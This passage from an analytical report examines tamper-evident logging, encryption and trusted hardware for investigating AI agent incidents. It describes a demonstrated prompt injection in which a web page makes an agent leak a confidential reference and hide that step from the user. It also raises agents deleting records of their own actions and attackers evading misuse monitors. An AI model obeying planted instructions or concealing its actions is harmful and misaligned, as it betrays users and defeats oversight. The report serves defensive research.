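| 2 | The agent reads the auditor's address from memory | a94b | 03d7 |
| 3 | The agent calls the mail program | 51f0 | e86a |
| 4 | The mail program accepts the message | d2c8 | 4b15 |

Entry 1 comes before the change, so its digest stays the same. Entry 2's digest is now 03d7. The calculation for entry 3 starts from 03d7 instead of a94b, so its digest changes even though its text did not, and entry 4's digest changes for the same reason. If the editor left the old digests in place, anyone who recomputed the chain would notice the mismatch.

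A careful editor would also recompute the chain. H is public and needs no key, so the last three digests can be replaced in an instant. The new chain would be consistent, and only someone who had kept a copy of d2c8 from before the change could tell. That one value is enough to check all four entries, and the last digest of a much longer chain would be enough to check every entry in it.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder for AI agents and tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With a hash chain alone, their checking program caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. The simulated attacker apparently left the later digests unchanged, so the result is little evidence of whether a hash chain would catch a competent insider. A more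 informative test used forked histories, in which a second version of events has its own valid chain. No check within the log could expose the second version, but comparing it with digests stored outside the log exposed it every time.

### Proving one entry among a million

A chain works poorly when the investigator should see only one session. To check that an early entry belongs to the chain, the investigator must recompute every later link, which requires all the later entries or at least their digests. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter.

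To build a tree for the bank's log, the software first hashes each entry separately, giving d1 to d4. It then hashes the digests in pairs:

- d12 = H(d1 followed by d2)
- d34 = H(d3 followed by d4)
- root = H(d12 followed by d34)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company hands over entry 3, d4 and d12. The investigator hashes entry 3 to get d3, combines it with d4 to get d34, combines d12 with d34, and compares the result with a root that the company committed to earlier. The other three entries stay private.

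Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one digest to the proof. A tree of 1,048,576 entries (2^20) has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A bank supervisor could use the proof to confirm that a session was in the AI company's log without receiving other customers' records.

Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, also describe consistency proofs, which are similarly short. A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains all of an older one, unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Together the two proofs let outsiders keep an untrusted logger honest. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, treat this as the purpose of such a log, but stress that it works only if somebody asks for the proofs.

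The technique already works at very large scale in Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle-tree logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites Symantec, whose improper certificates came to light in these logs.

### Leaving digests with an outside party

Both kinds of proof need an earlier digest that the log's owner cannot change, so somebody else has to hold it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes a process for AI agents in which the software records an event, converts it to a standard format, hashes it, and deposits the digest outside the environment where the agents run. Without the standard format, two programs could write the same event with its fields in a different order and get different digests. Later, an investigator obtains the entry from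 its owner, hashes it again, and compares the result with the deposited digest.

If a record's digest matches the one deposited with an outside party, this proves that the exact record existed by the time of the deposit and that nobody has changed it since. The outside party needs neither the log nor a decryption key. A digest can still reveal an entry that is easy to guess, because anyone can hash a guess and compare. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda rejects plain hashes of email addresses for this reason. Adding a long secret random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

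A regulator could hold the deposited digests. At one digest an hour, a bank supervisor would receive about 280 kilobytes a year from each firm, and a thief who stole them would find no account details. A commercial timestamping service could instead sign each digest and its arrival time. The third option is a public ledger, or blockchain, which many independent computers copy and extend under shared rules.

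Bindschaedler and colleagues compare all of these options except the regulator. They find a timestamping service cheap and simple, but the parties must agree in advance to trust it. A public ledger costs more, but it needs no such agreement and keeps the digest even if the log's owner fails. They think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for purely internal audits.

By that reasoning, a bank and its AI company hardly need a blockchain, because they can name a depositary in their contract. The case for a ledger is stronger when it comes to people who did not sign that contract, such as the account holders in the bank's file. But a ledger would give them only the digest. They would still need the entry and its proof from whoever holds the log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger cannot force anyone to provide them.

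Brömme prefers a ledger and illustrates its use with a hypothetical security team's agents. One agent finds a suspicious cloud setting, a second recommends a repair, a human analyst approves it, a third agent makes the change, and a fourth checks the result. The team deposits digests of six records in the ledger, from the first finding to the final state. If someone later edits a transcript, it no longer matches the deposited digest. Brömme has not built or tested the system.

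In the scenario, an auditor might also ask whether the analyst approved the change before the agent made it. Deposit times may not show this, because deposits can reach a ledger in a different order from the events, and records in the same batch share one deposit time. Brömme therefore adds a controller that numbers the events and links each to the one before, but the auditor then has to trust the controller's numbering.

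Digests could also provide some evidence about the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say investigators still need a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents behind it. With that link, investigators could tell whether the model they were testing was the one that caused the harm. A deposited digest of the model's weights would supply part of the link, but would not show that those weights had handled a particular request.

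### False, missing and late entries

A digest protects a false entry as well as a true one. If hidden instructions led the bank's agent to send the file to a stranger but log the auditor's address as the recipient, every later check would pass. Brömme warns that a compromised logging system could also suppress the real message and deposit the digest of a harmless substitute.

Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's call write its own record. In his design, Sello, the mail service would sign a receipt for the call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. The receipt contains digests of what the service received and returned. The bank could compare these with its own log, and a false address would produce a mismatch. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time, so speed is no obstacle. But services have little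 reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption at zero. A service that colluded with the agent's operator could also sign a false receipt.

Missing entries are harder to detect than altered ones. If an agent acts through a channel that the recorder does not cover, the event never enters the chain and so leaves no gap in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say that their recorder does not guarantee completeness. They also deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, partly because AI companies may forbid customers to log it. Ezell and colleagues wanted companies to retain that reasoning, so a log could pass every integrity check and still lack what an investigator needs.

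One partial remedy is to force all tool calls through a single gateway that records them, and to use protected hardware to prove that the gateway is running the published code. Another is to compare the agent's log with those of the services it called. Neither works if the agent bypasses the gateway and uses services that keep no records. Pustozerova and colleagues still list the completeness of incident reports as an open research question.

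A log's operator can also leave entries out of search results. In Figuera's example, an operator returns ten matching receipts when twenty exist. Each of the ten comes with a valid proof, and nothing reveals the other ten. An investigator can avoid this by downloading the whole log and searching it independently, but with an AI company's log that would expose every customer. Sending copies of each entry to several independent logs also works, as long as at least one of them is run honestly.

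The owner can change an entry freely until it deposits the digest, so more frequent deposits leave less time for changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost of deposits for 100,000 events, assuming one event a second and illustrative network fees. The cheaper network in their estimate is a secondary one that settles its records on Ethereum, a large public blockchain.

| Events per deposit | Time open to changes | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the secondary network |
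|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The right interval between deposits depends on who might edit the log. The bank learned of its incident after three days, so even a daily deposit would have covered the relevant entries before any employee had a reason to falsify them. An agent hiding its own actions could alter the log within seconds. An operator could also withhold a deposit, so the outside party should expect deposits on a schedule and report any that are late.

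### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest AI company could keep two logs, showing the bank one in which the bank's own instructions caused the error and the supervisor another in which nothing unusual happened. Each log would have its own root, and its proofs would all verify against that root. Researchers call this a split view, and a reader who deals only with the company cannot detect it.

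People can detect whether a company has shown them different versions of a log by comparing the roots they received. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) points out that if the company signs every root, two conflicting signatures also identify it as the culprit. Comparison is difficult on the web, where billions of browsers would have to exchange what they had seen. In 2020 Meiklejohn and colleagues found almost no working system for doing this. Treitz reports that none of the major browsers with a known policy checks for itself that a certificate is in the log, partly because asking would reveal which sites a person visits. For users who opt in, Chrome has a sample of certificates checked. Treitz finds that without such audits, Certificate Transparency still depends on the honesty of log operators.

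The bank and its supervisor could compare roots by exchanging 32 bytes. Split views seem a much smaller problem for AI incidents than for the web, provided the parties check. An injured person who doesn't know who else has seen the log is in a weaker position, because they don't know whom to compare roots with.

Independent witnesses can compare a log's roots for everyone. A witness keeps the latest root it has seen from a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. It doesn't read the entries, so it can serve an AI company's log as easily as any other. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) calculates that with more than 3,000 participants checking each entry, up to 1,000 could collude and still be unable to rewrite the log's history.

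Valsorda considers a rule that accepts a version of the log once any three of ten witnesses have signed it. A company could then get three witnesses to sign one version and three others to sign a different one. To rule this out, whoever monitors the log must see eight witnesses sign the same version, because the remaining two are too few to approve another. Real witness networks are still small. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians, all backed by a single team.

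A public ledger gives every reader the same root without relying on witnesses. According to *Contour* (2017), an attacker could defeat this only by cutting a reader off from the real network or splitting the blockchain.

### Erasing personal data

People may have a legal right to have their data erased, but removing an entry from a tamper-evident log looks like tampering. The usual solution is to store the content encrypted outside the chain or tree and put only its digest inside. The company can then destroy the content or its key without breaking the proofs for everyone else's entries.

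In the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the software calculates each entry's key from a key for the whole batch. Deleting an entry's key does not destroy it permanently, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again, so the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key. The researchers do not claim that doing so satisfies European data protection law. Compliance depends partly on whether the remaining digests and metadata can still be linked to a person.

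A dishonest company could also hide a session by claiming to have erased it at the user's request. An investigator could use the digest to prove that the session had existed, but not what it contained. Valsorda observes of his own system that losing an original would look exactly like hiding it. A dated entry recording the request would help, if the investigator could confirm that the user had made it. Routine deletion would cause a similar problem. If Anthropic deposited digests of the conversations it keeps for 30 days, after a month there would be nothing left to check them against.

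## Keys held by the customer, and services that keep no log

Some customers do not want the AI company to keep any log. Under zero data retention, the company discards each prompt and answer once it has processed the request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes these terms, which are open to eligible businesses that connect to its models through their own software. Automated safety checks still scan each request during processing, but OpenAI's staff cannot read it later. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* notes that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans cannot get these terms.

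The case for zero data retention is that a company cannot leak data it never kept, and no court can make the company hand it over. The newspapers' copyright suit gave this some support. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the preservation order forced OpenAI to store chats that ordinary users had deleted, but that OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. Customers may also want to protect data that isn't personal. According to the same article, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 under Anthropic's 30-day rule because its private test questions would have ended up in Anthropic's log.

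Zero-retention agreements have exceptions. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with these agreements. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes flagged content and legal holds from its zero-retention terms, along with several features that cannot work without storage. Batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests at once, stores data for 29 days. Uploaded files stay until someone deletes them or they expire. Anthropic's hosted service for running agents keeps full session transcripts until the customer deletes them. Anthropic also warns customers not to rely on its software to block features that their terms don't cover. An investigator who hears that the AI company kept nothing should ask which features the agent used. If the hypothetical bank's payments agent had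 uploaded the reconciliation file to Anthropic's file store, the file might still be there.

When the AI company has kept nothing, the customer's records are the only full account of what passed between them. The customer's software sends every prompt and receives every answer, so it can record them if someone sets it up to. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention moves the burden of forensic work to the customer rather than removing it. A large bank can probably do that work, but a small firm that bought an agent to save on staff may find out only after an accident that it recorded nothing useful, and then nobody can reconstruct what happened.

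Ezell and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI companies set restrictive eligibility criteria for zero data retention. They argued that this could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse, and it probably would, because criminals would find it harder to get a service that keeps no log. But it would not help investigators after an accident at a respectable customer like the bank, which would pass any sensible eligibility check. Requiring customers to keep their own log in exchange for zero data retention would help more, and two designs announced in 2026 come close to that.

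### OpenAI's enterprise key management

A customer can also leave the log with the AI company and keep control of the key. OpenAI offers this as enterprise key management, a form of envelope encryption in which the customer controls the second key, R. It is available for OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, and for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces with a named account representative.

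| Key | OpenAI's name for it | Who produces it | Where it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, the data key | DEK | OpenAI | In the memory of OpenAI's machines, for about an hour |
| E_R(K), the encrypted data key | eDEK | The customer's key service, when OpenAI asks | In OpenAI's storage, beside the data |
| R, the second key | KEK, or master key | The customer | In the customer's key service at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or in a separate system behind it |

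OpenAI calls the customer's key service to encrypt each new K and to recover K when reading stored data, but not for every message. According to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, it holds data keys in memory to save time and money and to keep working if the customer's key service briefly fails. The key service's records therefore show when OpenAI fetched a key, but not how many messages OpenAI then decrypted with it. Anthropic offers eligible organisations a similar option and promises, in *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, that the customer's cloud provider will record every operation Anthropic performs with the key.

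An AI company can still read a log encrypted with a customer-managed key. OpenAI, for example, can decrypt stored conversations for as long as the customer permits it. The customer can end that access by revoking the key. Revocation typically takes effect within an hour, once the data keys in memory expire and OpenAI has to ask the key service for them again.

If the customer permanently revokes the master key R, OpenAI still has every file but can't read any of them. Each file needs its own key K, which OpenAI has only in the encrypted form E_R(K), and only R can decrypt that, so a new master key doesn't help. OpenAI describes the data as "shredded" and tells customers that their only remedy is to start a new workspace. In principle, a customer that had only suspended OpenAI's permission could restore it while R still existed. But OpenAI advises customers to test revocation only in a sandbox,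 because revocation on a live workspace would make existing data permanently inaccessible.

When a customer rotates a key rather than revoking it, its key service encrypts new data with new key material but keeps the old material to read older data. An investigator who hears that a customer "changed its keys" during an incident needs to know whether it rotated or revoked them, because the log is still readable after rotation but may be lost after revocation.

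### Private Safety Processing

The automated checks that OpenAI already runs for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately, so they can miss attacks spread across several interactions, like those that led Anthropic to adopt its 30-day rule. Axios reported an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then ask about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

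On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding such patterns without showing its staff the conversations. The customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and software looks for risks across related interactions. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of those keys.

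When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can look up the conversations in its own systems and may share them with OpenAI to appeal a decision or help investigate abuse. OpenAI's staff don't see the content unless the customer shares it.

OpenAI still calls this zero data retention, although someone now retains the data. This helps investigators, because software can connect two conversations a week apart only if something from the earlier one survives, so at least part of the log should exist when an accident comes to light. But OpenAI's announcement gives no retention period, and a log built to detect misuse may leave out information an accident investigator needs. Gogia describes the system as privacy-preserving misuse detection and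 stresses that it is not a forensic record. OpenAI has not claimed that it is one.

OpenAI's progress on the system is unclear. In August the company was testing it with early customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the technical details were not public. OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and share a technical white paper in September. By early December there was no public sign of either, though customers may have received more than OpenAI has announced.

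### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in June, when it began keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. Many regulated firms found it difficult to use the models on those terms, and on 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three options, which customers can adopt separately:

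- The customer can store the log in its own cloud account, under its own access rules.
- It can encrypt the log with its own keys.
- It can choose fully automated review, in which no Anthropic employee looks at the conversations.

Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked the customer's credentials. Any flag goes to the customer's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers will have to staff the alert queue themselves. It also notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the window, so outsiders cannot judge whether an attacker could escape notice by spacing out requests.

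Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, spent months working on the design with Anthropic. The center's president, Scott DePasquale, said they wanted to settle who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

These customers wanted their own keys for largely practical reasons. If Anthropic stores a bank's data, it becomes another data vendor, and the bank has to notify its customers and update contracts. Banks also have internal rules on how to store and audit sensitive data. In many regulated industries, strict rules limit who may see privileged legal documents or non-public information. The firms' own reviewers already have the training and clearance, so these customers accepted that a person should check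 the flags but wanted that person to be their own employee. Munish Kumar Sharma, chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

These are good reasons, but they are large customers' reasons. Anthropic consulted more than 100 such customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Its announcement mentions no accident investigators or consumer groups, and the design does little for people harmed by a customer's agent.

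Anthropic has delivered more of its design than OpenAI has shown in public. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that the system had entered public beta. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the software creates a "Safety Case" when it detects a threat. The customer's security team can collect the case from its cloud storage or feed it into its other monitoring tools. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to consult the log to find out what happened. The software also looks for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into a database.

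The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the versions sold through Amazon and Google, and will later cover Microsoft's. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own managed service, the cloud firm also operates the safeguards, so a supervisor would have to ask Amazon or Google some questions about how the monitoring worked. The bank would also lose some functions. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs from customers on the system, and on the most capable models, a customer-managed key disables structured outputs, a feature that forces answers into a fixed format.

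While the system was being built, Anthropic let eligible customers use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with plain zero data retention. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it had called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests. It may have been sensible to trust well-known firms with this waiver, but during those months an investigator would have depended entirely on the logs each firm chose to keep.

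The new arrangement would serve an investigator fairly well in the bank's case. The misdirected email probably wouldn't trigger a flag, but the session should still be in the bank's cloud account, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that customers must keep the data for the same 30 days. Since the bank noticed the mistake on day three, it could copy the session to a safe place without asking Anthropic. Under the original 30-day rule, the bank would have had to rely on Anthropic to preserve its copy.

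### The suspect as key holder

Customer-held keys suit a bank because its supervisor can already inspect it. The supervisor can demand both the log and the key from the bank, which it knows and which needs the supervisor's goodwill to stay in business. The supervisor also doesn't have to persuade an AI company to open records that contain other customers' data.

Letting the customer hold the key works least well when the customer is the suspect. Suppose the bank's standing instructions had allowed the agent to send any file to any address, and the bank's managers realised this before the supervisor called. Under OpenAI's enterprise key management, they could revoke the key and make the log unreadable in about an hour. A preservation order served on OpenAI would save only ciphertext, so the order would have to bind the bank before its managers revoked the key.

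Revocation is a clumsy way to destroy evidence because it shuts down the whole workspace, including everything the bank's staff still need, and OpenAI would know when its requests for keys began to fail. Deleting one session from the bank's own storage would be much easier. Under Anthropic's design, the customer sets the access rules for that storage, so a dishonest administrator could presumably remove the session and leave the rest. Even at an honest bank, an agent with broad rights in the same cloud account could delete the record of its own actions.

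The AI company could make such deletions detectable at little cost by giving an outside party a digest of each record before the customer stores the record. Neither company mentioned this in its announcement.

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials, or a clerk uses the bank's agent to commit fraud, the bank's security team is the right group to tell. But if the customer is running the fraud, the flag warns the culprit. OpenAI's design handles this somewhat better because the company learns the category and severity and can cut the customer off. Anthropic's announcement describes no equivalent signal to Anthropic. Even OpenAI, though, would have little to give the police. Its reviewers decide on referrals by reading conversations in context, and they could not identify a victim or judge an imminent threat from a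 category and severity rating. Restricting eligibility, as Ezell and colleagues proposed, is more useful here than it was for accidents because it excludes at least some of the likely culprits.

The customer can also be the accuser. If the bank blames a model update, it decides which sessions to show, much as OpenAI chose the search terms in the newspapers' case, and the AI company might be unable to check the claim or defend itself. The bank's log alone would not settle the dispute, because the AI company holds its own part of the evidence, and each side would have a reason to be selective.

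A customer's insolvency can leave investigators without a usable log even if everyone is honest. The customer pays a cloud firm to store the log and usually to run the key service, and both may disappear when the payments stop. An administrator who takes over the customer's business may not know that a key matters until it is gone. If the log is on the AI company's servers, the files will outlast the customer, but nobody will be able to read them without the key.

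A customer in another country may be outside the investigator's jurisdiction. OpenAI held both the log and the keys, so it could pass information about a user to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil. If a foreign customer holds the only key, the investigator can serve an order on the AI company at home but will need help from a foreign court or regulator to read the log. Getting that help could take longer than the customer keeps the log.

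People with no contract with any of the firms involved have the fewest options. The reconciliation file might include the details of a supplier's employee who has no account at the bank and has never used the AI company's model, so she has no contract under which to demand the log from either firm. If she sues, she faces the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues described, and she may have to fight it separately against the bank, the AI company and the cloud firm. The victim of a cyberattack by an AI agent could be worse off still, because he might learn which model the agent used but not which customer ran it. The AI company could have searched for the attack when it held the logs itself, but if they are spread across its customers' accounts, the victim has to know which customer to ask.

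*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises the related legal question of whether a claimant suing the AI company could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. The article appeared soon after OpenAI's preview, and neither company had addressed the question by then.

### Software that reads what staff cannot

Both designs depend on software that reads conversations the AI company's employees cannot see. The article's main objection is that neither company had explained how this works. Software that the company wrote has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored, so a promise that employees cannot see the data does not cover the company's systems. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to classify something as unsafe.

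Anthropic has since provided more detail about where the data goes. Pogorelec reports that only automated monitoring can access conversation content on the provider's side, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud firms' can review it. But outsiders still cannot check this restriction. The customer's key records can show when Anthropic's systems used the key, but not whether the program that read the conversation only returned a flag or also saved a copy for a person to read.

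This matters in an investigation because both sides may want to know who had access. If account details from the bank's log turned up for sale, the bank would suspect the monitoring software and the AI company would suspect the bank's staff. It also affects what a court might order. If the company can change the software to copy conversations out, a judge might one day tell it to.

Gogia thinks the approach is entirely feasible, since security firms have long worked with signals derived from data they do not keep, and that the hard part is verification. One answer, which OpenAI seems to have considered, is to combine encryption with trusted execution environments, hardware that hides data even from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes this in the talk *Improving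 Safety with Privacy* and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a particular difficulty because the program now reading a customer's log may not be the version the customer checked.

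## Protected hardware that examines logs without revealing them

If an AI company runs its log-reading software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the software can hold the key to the log without any person having it. Outsiders then have to trust the software and the chip manufacturer, but not every administrator at the company.

### How a distant machine proves what it is running

The processor encrypts the memory of a trusted execution environment (TEE) and stops every other program on the machine from reading or changing it. Current TEEs can protect a whole virtual machine, so companies can run existing software inside one, and Nvidia makes graphics chips that extend the protection to AI models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this protection slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero.

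Isolation doesn't tell anyone outside which program is inside. Remote attestation does, by having the chip sign a statement about the software it has loaded. Suppose the hypothetical bank's supervisor holds a key to the payments agent's log and wants to give it to a log-reading program on the AI company's machine. The exchange would go roughly like this:

1. As the machine starts, the processor and startup software hash what they load, including the operating system and the log-reading program. The resulting digests are the measurement, and changing one line of code would change it.
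2. The supervisor's computer connects and sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it.
4. The chip signs a report that ties the measurement to the nonce and the public key. Its signing key comes from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
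5. The supervisor's computer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the firmware is recent enough, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches a program the supervisor has approved.
6. If every check passes, the supervisor's computer encrypts the log key with the program's public key and sends it.

The nonce stops anyone from replaying an old report, and the public key ensures that the log key reaches the program the report describes.

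Attestation could also link a piece of behaviour to the exact model behind it, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun wanted. If the measurement covers the model's weights and somebody keeps the signed report with the log, the report is good evidence of which model handled the session.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is benign. Someone still has to audit the source code and rebuild the program from it to confirm that it produces the attested measurement.

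TEEs also protect less well against people with physical access to the machine. Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. *πCreds* (2026) notes that researchers have extracted a chip's attestation key by placing a device on the connection to its memory. An attacker with that key can sign a false report for any program. This is a problem for incident investigations because the AI company under investigation may own the building that houses the machine. Reports from the same machine would be better evidence if it were in an independent firm's data centre.

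Outsiders must also trust the chip's design. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On TEEs for privacy preserving monitoring in AI governance* argues that a law could require manufacturers to let outside experts audit their designs confidentially.

### CORDE and the rule of "confine or declare"

A program that examines logs inside protected hardware is useful only if it can report something, but its report may reveal what the hardware was protecting. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that keeps everything a user submits, and everything the system derives from it, inside the hardware by default. Before any of this data leaves, the system must "declare" it by recording the exact contents, the recipient and a stated reason where the user can read them. The rule covers data sent to the AI company and to outside services,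 such as a search engine.

CORDE uses two services in separate TEEs. The inference service runs the model and the agent, and the ledger service stores declarations. When the agent tries to call an outside tool, the inference service sends a declaration to the ledger and makes the call only after the ledger confirms that it has stored the declaration.

The inference service enforces this order in its code. It wraps incoming data in a type labelled with the user's identity. The functions that send data out reject that type and accept only a declared value, which the software creates after the ledger confirms the record. The agent can use a declared value once, and only for the recipient named in the record. A checking program searches the agent's code and the libraries it calls for ways to bypass the wrapper. Shiina and colleagues still assume that some components are trustworthy, including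 the software that runs the model.

The ledger numbers each user's declarations consecutively. When a user requests their declarations, the ledger signs the latest number together with a nonce from the user. If that number is 12 and the user receives only 11 records, one is missing. The user can also check that the inference service writes to the same ledger they are reading, which rules out a split view. For data leaving the hardware, CORDE therefore comes closer to a complete record than the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, provided the trusted components work correctly.

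CORDE also keeps the conversations themselves, encrypted, on ordinary storage. The ledger manages the conversation key and releases it only to an inference service that has the approved measurement and uses the same ledger. The AI company therefore holds the files, but none of its staff can decrypt them. If a court ordered the company to write a version of the software that copied conversations out, that version would have a different measurement, and the ledger would not release the key to it.

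### An investigation inside the hardware

Shiina and colleagues use an invented secret to demonstrate how an investigation would work. A user gives an agent a confidential support reference and tells it not to send the reference to outside services. Later the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a planted instruction to open a "verification" address that includes the reference, and to leave this step out of the answer. The agent follows the instruction and tells the user only that the café is open from 7 AM to 7 PM.

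The user later inspects the declarations and finds the reference in an outgoing web address. The user sends the AI company a summary that identifies the conversation and the strange address but leaves out the secret. The company passes the summary to an investigating agent inside the inference service. The agent loads the saved conversation and reads all of it, including the secret and the planted instruction.

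The company asks for a causal timeline of at most 150 words, with confidential values removed, and does not mention prompt injection or identify the page responsible. The investigating agent reports that the instruction came from a tool's response, that the user had not authorised it, and that the agent under investigation had sent the reference despite the user's explicit request. The report omits the secret, and CORDE declares the report to the user before the company receives it.

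This is close to what the bank would want. The AI company could learn, without seeing any account details, that an invoice had misled the payments agent. Anyone at the bank who had checked the declaration on the day of the mistake would also have seen the wrong email address.

The demonstration is a single case, though, and the secret stayed out of the report only because the investigating model left it out. If the model had included it, CORDE would have recorded the leak and delivered the report anyway. The investigating agent's instructions told it to treat saved messages as evidence and not to obey them, but the first agent had a similar warning about tool results and still obeyed the web page. Both agents ran on the same model, so an attacker could perhaps plant a second instruction for the investigator.

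The log also lacked part of the cause because the researchers had switched off the model's written reasoning. As with EchoLeak, nobody could tell whether the agent mistook the planted text for a real request or recognised it as planted and complied anyway. The reason given in the declaration didn't help, because it was only that the system was executing a tool the model had selected, which would be true of almost any tool call.

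### Speed and accuracy

The researchers tested CORDE on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran 723 tasks both with and without declarations. Declarations increased the average time per task from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, and the agent made between 18 and 19 tool calls per task. The agent's behaviour did not change, and it completed the same 13% of tasks either way, a low score that reflects the model and its setup.

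The overhead looks small partly because the model was slow. Declarations took about 0.8 seconds per task, so they would add roughly 5% if everything else ran ten times faster. That would still be a small slowdown for most uses.

The accuracy test is more important for investigators. The simulated services kept their own record of 13,402 tool requests, and every request matched a declaration, including the tool's name and the data sent. When the researchers made ledger writes fail, the corresponding requests were never sent. They describe these results as evidence about the implementation, not a formal proof.

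A ledger running on three machines could store about 877 declarations a second, enough for roughly 7,300 AppWorld tasks running at once. A larger service could give each customer a separate ledger.

### What CORDE takes on trust

CORDE assumes that the AI company will not cheat in ways users could detect, because it wants to keep their trust. The company could, for instance, declare a block of ciphertext that only it can decrypt, or hide a secret in harmless-looking text. Shiina and colleagues expect the company to avoid such tricks because the record would remain for later scrutiny. That is plausible in ordinary business, but less so after a serious accident, when the record might harm the company more than losing its users' trust would. The deterrent also depends on users reading their declarations, and few people are likely to read thousands of them.

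The design relies on trust in the hardware manufacturer and does not cover side-channel attacks, which extract information from signals such as a program's timing or power use. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a proposal for private audits inside TEEs, warns that these attacks remain possible.

CORDE does not guarantee that anyone can recover the log. The company can delete the stored files or block access to them. The user would then see an error rather than a record that falsely looked complete, but could not tell whether the cause was a cover-up or a crash. The ledger's keys exist only in the protected memory of its machines. If too many machines fail at once, the rest cannot form a quorum, the number needed to agree on the ledger's contents. The keys are then lost, and so are the declarations and saved conversations. The underlying software supports recovery shares, which are pieces of a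 key kept for such failures, but CORDE does not assume that anyone uses them. An AI company that ran every machine could therefore make the evidence unreadable by switching them all off, much as a customer could by revoking its key.

Software updates raise a similar question of control. The ledger gives the conversation key to one approved version of the inference service, and Shiina and colleagues do not explain how it would accept a new version. If it never did, an update would lock everyone out of older conversations. But anyone who could add versions to the approved list could approve a program that copied conversations out, and would in effect hold the key.

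### Adding a regulator

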